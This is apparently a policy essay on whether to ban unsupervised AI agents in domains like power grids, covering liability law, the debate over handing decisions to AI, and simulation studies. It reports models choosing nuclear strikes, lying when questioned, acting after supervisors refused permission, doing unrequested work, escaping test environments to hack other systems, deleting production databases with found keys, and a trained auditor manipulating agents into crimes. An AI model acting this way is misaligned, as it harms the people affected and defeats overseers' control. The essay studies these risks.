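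A ban on unsupervised agents in a few domains would leave most of the industry alone. Companies could still build the models, sell them for other uses and supply supervised agents to utilities. They would lose some sales and experience, and a government can weigh that loss against the risk of a blackout. Rivera opposes new regulation but wants businesses to require human approval for major system changes, and thinks an agent advising a utility shouldn't automatically have unrestricted authority to act on its own advice. This is close to what a ban would require, but Rivera would leave the decision to each company.

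### Is existing law enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for relying on ordinary institutions in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with technologies such as electricity, and expect it to spread slowly through fields where mistakes are dangerous. Those fields already have regulators, and a badly controlled system is usually bad for business. They would rather make society resilient to failures than restrict the technology, and they favour controls such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions.

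The essay excludes military AI, so it can't settle what to do about weapons. Its forecast of slow adoption also depends on regulators staying cautious. Within nine months, Utah went from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it issue new ones, although only for acne.

Existing law provides several ways to hold a careless company liable. Suppose the grid agent opens the wrong breakers and a factory loses its stock. To win a negligence claim against the utility, the factory's owner must show that the utility owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. A utility that ignored government guidance and let an untested agent control its breakers would find it hard to argue that it had acted reasonably.

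The owner could bring a product liability claim against the companies that made the agent, arguing that its design was defective or that the developer failed to warn utilities of a known weakness. Agency law may also apply, since an employer can be responsible for what its agents do within their authority. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) expects this to make courts look more closely at the permissions, credentials and instructions that a company gave its AI agent.

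Regulators can use sector rules to act before any harm occurs. A medical board can discipline a doctor, and a transport regulator can suspend a permit. Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime already give policymakers tools to steer developers towards agents that allow appropriate human oversight. If so, a government could achieve much of what a ban is meant to do without passing one.

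In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, added this rule to state law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The Assembly's final vote was 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The law doesn't make the utility liable for everything its agent does. The utility can still argue that something else caused the blackout, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was partly to blame.

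Foreseeability may be the most useful of these defences. A developer could admit that its agent caused the blackout but say that nobody could have predicted the strange steps that led to it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers choose to build systems that are hard to predict, often for accuracy and efficiency, and should bear the consequences. For personal injuries, it proposes that courts recognise a duty of care more readily but still decide on the facts of each case whether the developer was careless.

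Courts have sometimes denied that duty even to people clearly hurt by a blackout. A tenant who fell on a dark staircase during New York's 1977 blackout sued Con Edison, the city's electricity company. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court ruled that the company owed him no duty, because his landlord was the customer for the building's shared areas. The court wanted to keep liability within manageable limits. That reason applies more strongly to larger blackouts, so the law may give victims the least protection in the worst disasters.

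In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Just Security, December 2026), Rossini also concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. A utility is easy to find and sue, but the model's developer may have no contract with the utility, let alone with the factory.

Responsibility is harder to trace when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the utility's agent passes a forecast to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's agent to choose the breakers, and no person picked that combination. Srinivasan (2026) points out that AB 316 stops a company from blaming the AI but doesn't determine which of the three companies should pay. Without a record of each handoff, the factory's owner may be unable to show whose agent went wrong. Srinivasan would require such records, give every agent a verifiable identity, and set rules for dividing the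 liability.

Some opponents of regulation don't think existing law is ready. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) reports that Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, considers it premature to rely on existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence). Anyone who opposes both a ban and lawsuits has to explain what else would restrain a careless utility.

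### Harm too large to pay for

Better liability rules would still not deter catastrophes enough, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion sells grid agents that have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion blackout. The expected harm is $50 million a year. But a court can take at most $5 billion, so the developer's expected loss is only $5 million a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

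The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes punitive damages that make companies pay for such risks before a disaster happens. If an agent causes a small accident that could easily have been a huge one, the court would add a penalty for the risk of the larger accident.

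Suppose ten small accidents of this kind occur for every catastrophe, so that the chance of a small accident is 1% a year. To make the developer bear the missing $45 million, a court would have to add $4.5 billion to the damages for each small accident, which the developer could just afford. If only two small accidents occur for every catastrophe, the penalty rises to $22.5 billion, which it couldn't pay. The court would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which supporters of a ban say nobody can measure.

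Compulsory insurance, which *Insuring emerging risks* recommends for some uses of AI, would help with losses that insurers can cover. An insurer that has to pay for blackouts has good reason to inspect the permissions the utility gives its agent and to charge more if the agent is unsupervised. But the insurer also needs an estimate of the risk, and its funds are limited. Criminal penalties could deter executives whose companies are too small to pay for the damage. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse those models.

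Liability does not work if the disaster destroys the courts. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, Weil calls a harm "practically non-compensable" if nobody could bring a lawsuit or collect the money afterwards. Nuclear war is one example. Weil also concedes in *The Limits of Liability* (2024) that liability is weak for weapons, because many governments are immune from lawsuits and officials respond more to political pressure than to financial losses.

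Liability is therefore a plausible substitute for a ban where a company can pay for the worst damage its agent could do. It might work for a hospital's appointment system or for a grid agent that can cut power to only one street. Supporters of a ban have the better argument when an agent could black out a region, because the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when the damage would exceed what the company could pay.

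### Handing decisions to AI for good

The most ambitious objection is that a ban would eventually keep people in charge of decisions that AI would make better. On 25 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They argue that if AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, to insist on human control. They often cite driverless cars as an example. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that this view is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

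Mills connected this view with Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. The article also reported Amodei saying that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman defended human agency over the future.

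Amodei rejected this account the same day and called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern, but distinguishes this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). His view on tasks is mixed, but he expects that giving AI more agency will often be desirable and "will save a lot of lives". He would accept limits on how autonomously AI builds its successors, according to Constantin (2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

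Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report. Castro also finds that the executives may be closer in practice than their language suggests. Altman, like Amodei, has called a handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and both their companies sell products that automate more and more work. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

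Amodei's distinction is useful, but it doesn't classify every decision a grid agent might make. Relieving an overloaded line looks like a task, but choosing which district loses power during a shortage is closer to governing, because it decides whose interests come first. An agent could do both within a minute. A utility could leave the choice of districts to people by having a public body set the order of priority in advance, while the agent works out which breakers to open.

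Supporters of a ban can point out that the wider argument requires AI to *demonstrably* do better, and that nobody has shown this for rare catastrophes. Even if somebody did, some supporters would still object, because voters can remove an official who makes bad decisions but may have no way to remove a system that everyone depends on. Amodei makes a related point about government when he says that efficiency cannot justify giving up self-determination.

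Handing control to an agent is also harder to reverse than a ban. A utility that lets an agent control grid switching and lays off its operators may need years to train new ones. Until then, it would have to run the grid with an agent it no longer trusted.

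## How often models choose catastrophic actions

Nearly all the evidence about how often agents choose catastrophic actions comes from simulations, and the results vary widely. In one 2026 study, models used nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 war games, while in another they recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers. Both studies tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers built their tests and counted the results, so neither figure can serve as the behaviour factor in the formula for a real power grid.

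### Twelve models at war and in the laboratory

Xu and colleagues tested 12 models as agents in four scenarios. In two, the agent makes decisions for a country that is either seeking dominance through war or resisting an invasion, and the catastrophic action is a nuclear strike. In the other two, the agent works for a laboratory that either wants international awards in biology or is trying to stop a pandemic with genetic technology, and the catastrophic action is human gene editing. Gene editing would not necessarily kill many people or do damage on a national scale, so the laboratory results are weaker evidence about catastrophe.

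In each round, the agent writes out its reasoning and picks an action from a list, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, describes what happens next. The list for the war scenario has 13 actions, including messages, tactical analyses and several ways to deploy weapons. One of the 13 is catastrophic. The researchers set the chance of a bad outcome at 75% in each round and made sure that the agent could not fully achieve its goal without doing harm. A run ends when the agent takes the catastrophic action or reaches 30 rounds. There were 100 runs for each model in each scenario, 4,800 in total.

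Most of the models took the catastrophic action, at rates from 13% to 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always declined in the war scenarios. About 72% of the catastrophic decisions came within the first ten rounds. Nearly all the models were more likely to launch a nuclear strike when resisting an invasion than when seeking dominance, perhaps because defence made the strike look justified.

A program that picked at random from the 13 war actions would launch the nuclear strike in 1 − (12/13)³⁰, or 91%, of 30-round runs, so a high rate doesn't by itself show that a model favours the strike. Further tests on GPT-4o give better evidence of a real tendency, because they varied conditions that wouldn't affect random choices. GPT-4o took the catastrophic action more often when the prompt described the action as more effective or when setbacks were more frequent, and less often when the prompt described worse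 consequences.

Stronger reasoning did not reliably make the models safer. Among ordinary models, those with higher scores on a reasoning benchmark took the catastrophic action less often. But models such as OpenAI's o1, which reason at length before answering, took it unusually often despite their higher scores. Models that reasoned better were also more likely to ask a supervisor for permission and go ahead after being refused.

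The researchers then questioned agents that had taken the catastrophic action without asking. An agent could admit it, deny it, answer vaguely or blame somebody else. As the penalty for confessing rose from diplomatic condemnation to nuclear retaliation, the deception rate rose from 15% to 72%. That rate includes vague answers, so it overstates how often agents lied outright. Even so, a utility could hardly rely on such an agent to report truthfully on its part in a blackout.

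### Giving the agent an exit or a rule

In the main runs, the agent had full authority and could not quit. Xu and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4o could abort the task when it faced harmful choices. GPT-4o then took the catastrophic action much less often, though still frequently, so part of the original rate came from the agent being unable to quit. The grid agent could quit by stopping and calling the operator, provided that somebody was on duty.

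When the instructions required GPT-4o to get a supervisor's permission for the catastrophic action, the supervisor either refused or gave no clear answer. Violations became so rare that the researchers raised the number of runs to 1,000 per scenario. GPT-4o acted without asking in at most 6 of the 1,000 runs for any scenario, and acted after failing to get approval in at most 8. It did neither in the scenario about seeking dominance.

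Xu and colleagues rightly conclude that written instructions don't guarantee safety. Even one unauthorised nuclear strike in 1,000 crises would be intolerable. But the result also shows how much a model's tendency to choose catastrophic actions depends on what operators tell it. The rates of 13% to 99% come from agents that were given full authority, no way out and repeated bad news.

The newest of these models came out in early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* is an older study in which one model at a time ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. The researchers called their work a proof of concept and warned that details of the prompts probably affected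 the results.

### Payne's war games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, the two models in a game assess the situation, predict the other's move and announce an intention. Each then chooses one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which need not match its announcement. Neither model sees the other's choice until both have committed.

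At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and 76% reached the level at which a state threatens to destroy its rival's cities. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, and when models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought the model fairly restrained. Payne can't be sure that the deadline caused the difference, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one in which defeat meant the end of the regime.

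Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose it in one, and the other two resulted from a rule that Payne included to represent accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that action with one up to three steps more severe. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, correctly objects that these accidents could only escalate, and counts 46 of them. An accident could also turn a nuclear threat into a battlefield strike, so the 95% may include some strikes that no model chose. Accidents can't explain the whole figure, though, because models openly argued for limited nuclear strikes in their written reasoning.

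### A benchmark with almost no nuclear use

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* has models advise real countries in 76 crisis scenarios, but not make the decisions. The models recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every prompt five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

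Models chose the same option in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, which the benchmark can't separate from bias. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was under discussion raised the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models.

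### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Payne's games | *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Leader of an invented state | Adviser to a real state |
| Length | About 16 turns on average | One answer |
| Opponent | A model that can escalate too | None that responds |
| Pressure | Often a deadline and the threat of total defeat | At most two added sentences |
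| Reward | More forceful actions gain territory | None |
| What counts as nuclear use | Any use by either side during the game | Use recommended in that answer |

Much of the gap between the studies' rates, 95% and 2%, comes from counting games in one and individual choices in the other. An average game contains about 31 choices, or about 16 for each of the two players. If each choice independently had a 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, the highest rate in the benchmark, 45% of games would include at least one. At 10% per choice, 96% would. According to the LessWrong post, which cites Payne's chart, actions at or above the level of a battlefield strike made up at most 11% of any model's choices. The difference between the studies is therefore closer to 11% against 2% than to 95% against 2%. This comparison is rough because choices in real games aren't independent.

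Payne's scoring probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. Each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. Threats against cities earn much less territory until somebody has used a battlefield nuclear weapon, which gives both sides a reason to use one. Civilian deaths don't affect who wins. The models never saw the numbers behind the options, but they could see territory change hands. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in its four open-ended games against other models and lost all of them, but it won six of eight games with a deadline.

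The stories also pushed the models towards nuclear use. In one, each leader reads that failing to strike first means "certain destruction" and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another game, Claude justified a nuclear threat partly by quoting a line from its instructions about an opportunity that might not come again. Payne replies that the prompts can't have dictated the results, because the same prompts led different models to behave very differently. That is true, but prompts can push every model in the same direction without making them all behave alike.

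*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. Models are trained on much more text about escalating than about backing down, because writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This could help explain why models threaten so readily in both studies. It can't explain why GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in most of its games but almost never recommended them in the benchmark, since its training data was the same in both cases.

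More realistic scenarios seem to give a result in between. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article by Leo Keay for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations of conflicts such as a 2030 war over Taiwan. Keay gave the model military doctrine and historical cases, and made it weigh escalation against restraint. A side tended to turn to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war, and usually kept their use limited. The article doesn't give rates, but it supports Payne's finding that models become more dangerous when they are losing.

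Payne told Axios that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*). The benchmark is closer to advising strategists than to controlling missiles, and for an adviser the frequent nuclear threats are the more worrying result.

### What a determined user can get from an agent

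In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) tried to trick models into committing crimes, unlike the researchers in the nuclear studies. They tested command-line agents, which write programs and run commands on a computer for long stretches with little supervision. The tasks came from US court records of real crimes. Another language model imitated the email accounts, databases and cloud services that the agents used, so the agents could do no real damage through them.

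When the researchers gave the agents the tasks directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all of them, GPT-5.2 refused 62% and Gemini 3 Flash refused 5%. They then had an automated auditor make the requests, using a language model they had trained to manipulate and deceive. The auditor splits a crime into innocent-looking jobs, rewords whatever the agent refuses, and returns the project to the last successful step if the agent stops halfway. All eight models eventually complied in all 30 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 took about 20 exchanges on average to comply, compared with four or five for the open models.

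Song and Qi grade the severity of the outcome with two scores from 0 to 100, both assigned by a language model acting as judge. The harm score (h) measures how much the agent helped with the crime. The catastrophic-risk score (c) measures how much damage the things it built could do if somebody used them at scale. If r is the share of tasks the agent refuses, the combined score is

(1 − r) × (h + c) ÷ 2.

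For Claude Haiku 4.5 under the auditor, r was 0, h was 98.6 and c was 65.7, which gives a score of about 82. The eight models scored between 65 and 83. The score is a grade for what the agent produced, not the probability of a catastrophe. The judge makes mistakes, such as marking two of GPT-5.2's runs as refusals when the agent had built the harmful product and labelled it as something protective.

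"Execution autonomy" measures how far an agent goes beyond its instructions, not how much authority it has. The judge scores each run against a reference run, set at 50, in which the auditor asked for a secure way to transfer money and the agent wrote an entire cryptocurrency payment system. Between 9% and 51% of runs scored above 60, depending on the model.

Of these results, execution autonomy is the best evidence of what agents do unprompted, because nobody asked for the extra work. But the agents may do just as much extra work on harmless jobs, and researchers would have to score those jobs as well to find out. Doing more than asked could be dangerous on a power grid even without a malicious user. If an operator asks an agent to relieve one line and it reorganises switching across the whole region, it has many more chances to cause a blackout.

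The refusal rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 79% of the time when Song and Qi tested it with Petri, an existing auditing tool, but never refused when they used their own auditor. A utility therefore can't assume that its agent will refuse an attacker just because it refused the testers. But the result doesn't show how often an agent would cause a catastrophe without an attacker, which is what the behaviour factor is supposed to measure.

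### Can training remove the tendency?

Training clearly changes how often models choose extreme actions. The 2024 study included a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. About 7% of that version's actions were nuclear, and it defended one strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The finished GPT-4 took no nuclear actions. Some of the difference may come from confusion rather than aggression, since the version without the training was also worse at following instructions.

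But this restraint may fail under pressure. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that. GPT-5.2 still showed some restraint, as it tried to confine its strikes to military targets and never deliberately chose all-out war. The grid agent might likewise behave well until it was running out of time and every repair had failed.

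Anthropic has looked for training that carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training them on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped. But models trained directly on cases like those in the test improved only on that test and not on separate audits.

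A regulator should take that failure seriously, because a developer could train its agent on the regulator's own blackout scenarios, and the agent could then pass the test without becoming safer anywhere else. The regulator would need to keep some scenarios secret and make them quite unlike the published ones. Also, a result of "about zero" on one test falls far short of showing that the rate is as low as one in a million.

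OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra shows that developers can't yet count on their models to behave well. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. The model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI found the problems before release, but a regulator can't assume that each new model will behave better than the last, and an agent that strays outside its task is poorly suited to controlling circuit breakers.

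Training can also make a model behave worse. To build their auditor, Song and Qi took Qwen3-235B, an open model that anyone can modify, and trained it on 598 examples of manipulative or callous behaviour. They then rewarded it for rewording harmful tasks so that other models would accept them. Without this training, the model refused to plan the crimes in all ten test cases. A utility that runs an open model therefore has to protect both its breakers and the model's files from tampering.

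### From a simulated crisis to a real control room

Simulated crises could make models look more dangerous than they are, because a model may treat the crisis as fiction and play a role. Payne's prompts describe one of the leaders as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, so a model that plays the part well will take risks. In the 2024 study, the models were told that their actions would have real-world consequences, but one sentence may not be enough to make them act as they would in a real crisis.

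Simulations can also make models look safer than they are, because they usually label the catastrophic option, such as a nuclear strike. On a power grid, the command that starts a blackout may look just like hundreds of harmless ones, so an agent that always refuses labelled catastrophes could still cause a blackout. The nuclear studies barely test for this kind of failure, although it is probably the more likely kind for a grid agent.

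Fixed lists of options cause another distortion. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice, and models chose it in 19% of their answers to the crisis prompts. Across the whole sample, the alternatives they proposed mostly combined the listed options or added conditions to them. In eight cases the new proposal was more restrained or cooperative than the model's usual answer, and in four it was more forceful. The fixed list therefore didn't hide a completely different set of preferences, but it left out the option of asking for more information, which is often a sensible adviser's first step.

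As Osogami warned, a model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Song and Qi gave an early version of their auditor a standard questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. It reported low levels of these traits under ordinary conditions, but high levels when the researchers assured it that the answers were for internal use and that it could be honest. They had deliberately trained this model on bad behaviour, and the assurance may have prompted it to play a different role. The example shows that a test can miss a tendency the model learned in training, but it doesn't show that commercial models hide anything.

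Panda and Reddie argue that war games between models show how models behave, not how people would act in a nuclear crisis. That limitation does not matter for estimating the behaviour factor. However, their warning against reading too much into highly stylised games does apply, because the rules in Payne's games differ from the conditions under which anyone would run a power grid.

### How many clean runs would be enough?

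Suppose a regulator wants to know that the grid agent causes a catastrophe in no more than one switching decision in a million. If 60 agents each make 200 such decisions a year, we would expect at most 0.012 catastrophes a year, a fifth of the 0.06 in the original example. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3 million decisions without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the rate is this low. If one catastrophe occurred during testing, they would need about 4.7 million. The 60 agents would take 250 years to make 3 million real decisions.

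A simulator could get through 3 million decisions much faster, but the situations would have to be substantially different. In the benchmark, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave nearly 30,000 answers to crisis prompts without recommending nuclear use, but the answers came from only 76 scenarios, with variations in the country and the wording. If every answer were independent, its true rate of recommending nuclear use would probably be below 1 in 10,000. If answers to the same scenario always agreed, the results would show only that the rate was below about 4%. The strength of the evidence is somewhere between those limits, and asking the same questions again would hardly improve it.

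Testers can reduce the number of runs by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a wrong command could start a regional blackout in only one decision out of 10,000. The agent would then meet the target if it failed in no more than 1% of those situations, and about 300 varied runs without a failure could show that. Engineers would also need to estimate how common the dangerous situations are, which they could do from the grid's records. This method covers only the dangers somebody thought to include, and they might not think of a misread sensor on a mild day.

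### What would settle it

Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement between the nuclear studies by running one current model through Payne's games and changing one condition at a time. They could remove the reward for territory, then the deadline, then the accidents, and finally make the model an adviser. If nuclear use nearly disappeared without the reward, the 95% figure would mostly reflect the game's design. If it persisted through every change, the case for keeping such models away from military decisions would be much stronger.

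The benchmark has no human baseline, and people should play the same games to provide one. A catastrophe rate for agents is of limited use in a debate about bans unless we also know how often trained people make the same choice under the same pressure. The benchmark paper does cite an earlier US–China war game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

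For the power grid, the most useful test would be a long trial in which the agent receives live readings and issues commands, but software blocks every command before it reaches a breaker and human operators run the grid as usual. The agent's prompts and tools should match those in real use, because an agent that is told it is only advising might behave differently. Engineers could then replay the same situations in a simulator that looks like a test and compare the agent's commands. If the commands matched, engineers would have good reason to trust the results of millions of simulated storms and heatwaves. If the agent behaved worse on the live readings, no number of safe simulated runs would justify letting it switch lines unsupervised.

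## Whether people still decide what agents can do

In the three-factor formula, people control both deployment and autonomy, because Xu and colleagues excluded hacking by agents, which they considered beyond the AI of early 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The formula therefore has to account for agents that gain power nobody gave them. But more often, people give an agent too much power themselves, sometimes without knowing it.

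### Power without permission

The autonomy factor treats what people allow an agent to do and what it is able to do as the same thing. If an agent can also gain power by itself, the factor becomes

P(power | deployment) = g + (1 − g) × t,

where g is the share of deployed agents that people allow to act freely, and t is the chance that one of the others gets the same power anyway within a year. In the invented grid example, g is 20%, or 60 of the 300 agents. If t is 1%, an average of 2.4 of the other 240 gain control of the breakers each year, and the factor rises only from 20% to 20.8%.

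That small rise could bring a much larger rise in risk, because an agent that has broken one limit to finish a task is probably more likely to break others. Suppose each of the 2.4 agents has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, instead of the usual 0.1%. Together they would add 0.24 expected catastrophes a year, four times as many as the 60 agents with permission. There is some evidence that breaking one limit goes with breaking others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". But OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a released model would do the same.

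The deployment factor has a similar problem. OpenAI chose to run the test, but Hugging Face, whose systems the models entered, had no say in it. OpenAI mainly blames a research model that it used only internally. In the grid example, the formula assigns no risk to the 2,700 operators that have no agent, although somebody else's agent could still get into their networks.

In some cases, people grant an agent some power and the agent takes more. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic's and Meta's agents hacked companies after the developers had mistakenly given them internet access during tests. The hacking went beyond anything the agents had permission to do. Developers can't revoke access they don't know an agent has, and one of Anthropic's three incidents went undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

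This weakens the precautionary argument for a ban, which assumes that the law can control deployment and autonomy. Suppose a ban made all 300 grid agents wait for approval. With t at 1%, about three would still gain control of the breakers each year, compared with about 62 without the ban. The ban would remove most of the danger, but the agents that still gained control would be the ones most prone to breaking limits. Regulators would also have to reduce t, for example by requiring one-way data links.

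### Access that nobody meant to give

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its live database and the backups, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The company had decided to use Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of a system for trying out changes. In a post reproduced by Readwise, the company's founder writes that the agent found a credential mismatch, decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, and searched for an access key, which it found in an unrelated file.

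PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web domains. It didn't know that the key could also delete live data, and Railway, the company hosting the data, had given no warning. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

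The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames a decision to give the agent access to the live system. If Crane's account is right, nobody decided this, but somebody left a powerful key where the agent could read it. A key that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent chose to do.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane, too, puts more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model. Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the live data and let a program delete both without confirmation. daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database* reports that Railway has since recovered the data and made deletions reversible for 48 hours. The model still did something nobody had asked for, much like the unrequested work Song and Qi measured as execution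 autonomy.

Other companies grant broad access deliberately. In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 unlimited rights, and the model mistook the live database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the backups saved only some of the data. The model already had enough access to do the damage, and it apparently didn't search for more or try to get round a rule. A login that worked only on the test database would have made the mistake harmless.

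In the 2025 database deletion that Stix and colleagues cite, people had rightly decided that the agent should change nothing, but they only gave it an instruction. Setting the database to read-only would have enforced the decision.

Companies still make this kind of mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a production company that gave an agent access to its main server and reportedly lost a finished season. If the agent had worked on a copy, the original would have survived.

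These losses were serious for the companies but far below the scale of a catastrophe. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, enough to show that such malfunctions are no longer isolated incidents. But Cyera sells security software, so it benefits from making the problem look large, and calculating a failure rate would also require the number of agents running.

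The PocketOS case also shows that an inspector can't measure autonomy just by reading an agent's settings. The inspector would have recorded an agent working in a test environment and missed the key in the other file. Suppose that 5% of the 240 grid agents that need approval can find a forgotten password for the breakers. Then 72 agents could switch breakers freely instead of 60, and people would have given the extra 12 that power only by leaving the password where they could find it.

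### How much autonomy people choose to grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses complete sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the tool calls instead of reading them themselves.

New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is more than 40%. The default setting requires approval for each action, so some of the increase may come from people learning to change it. People who reach 750 sessions also probably liked the tool more from the start than those who gave up, so the figures don't show that a typical person doubles the autonomy they grant. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more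 often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many are still watching.

The longest runs grew too. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models alone probably don't explain it. Anthropic suggests that regular users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

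Among the customers' agents, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from an agent with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. If people were involved in these as often as in the rest, about 2,200 happened without anyone.

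But the true number could be quite different, because people are less often involved in difficult work. They had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic also can't see whether customers review the results later, so its agents may look more autonomous than they are. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the data provide very little evidence about power grids.

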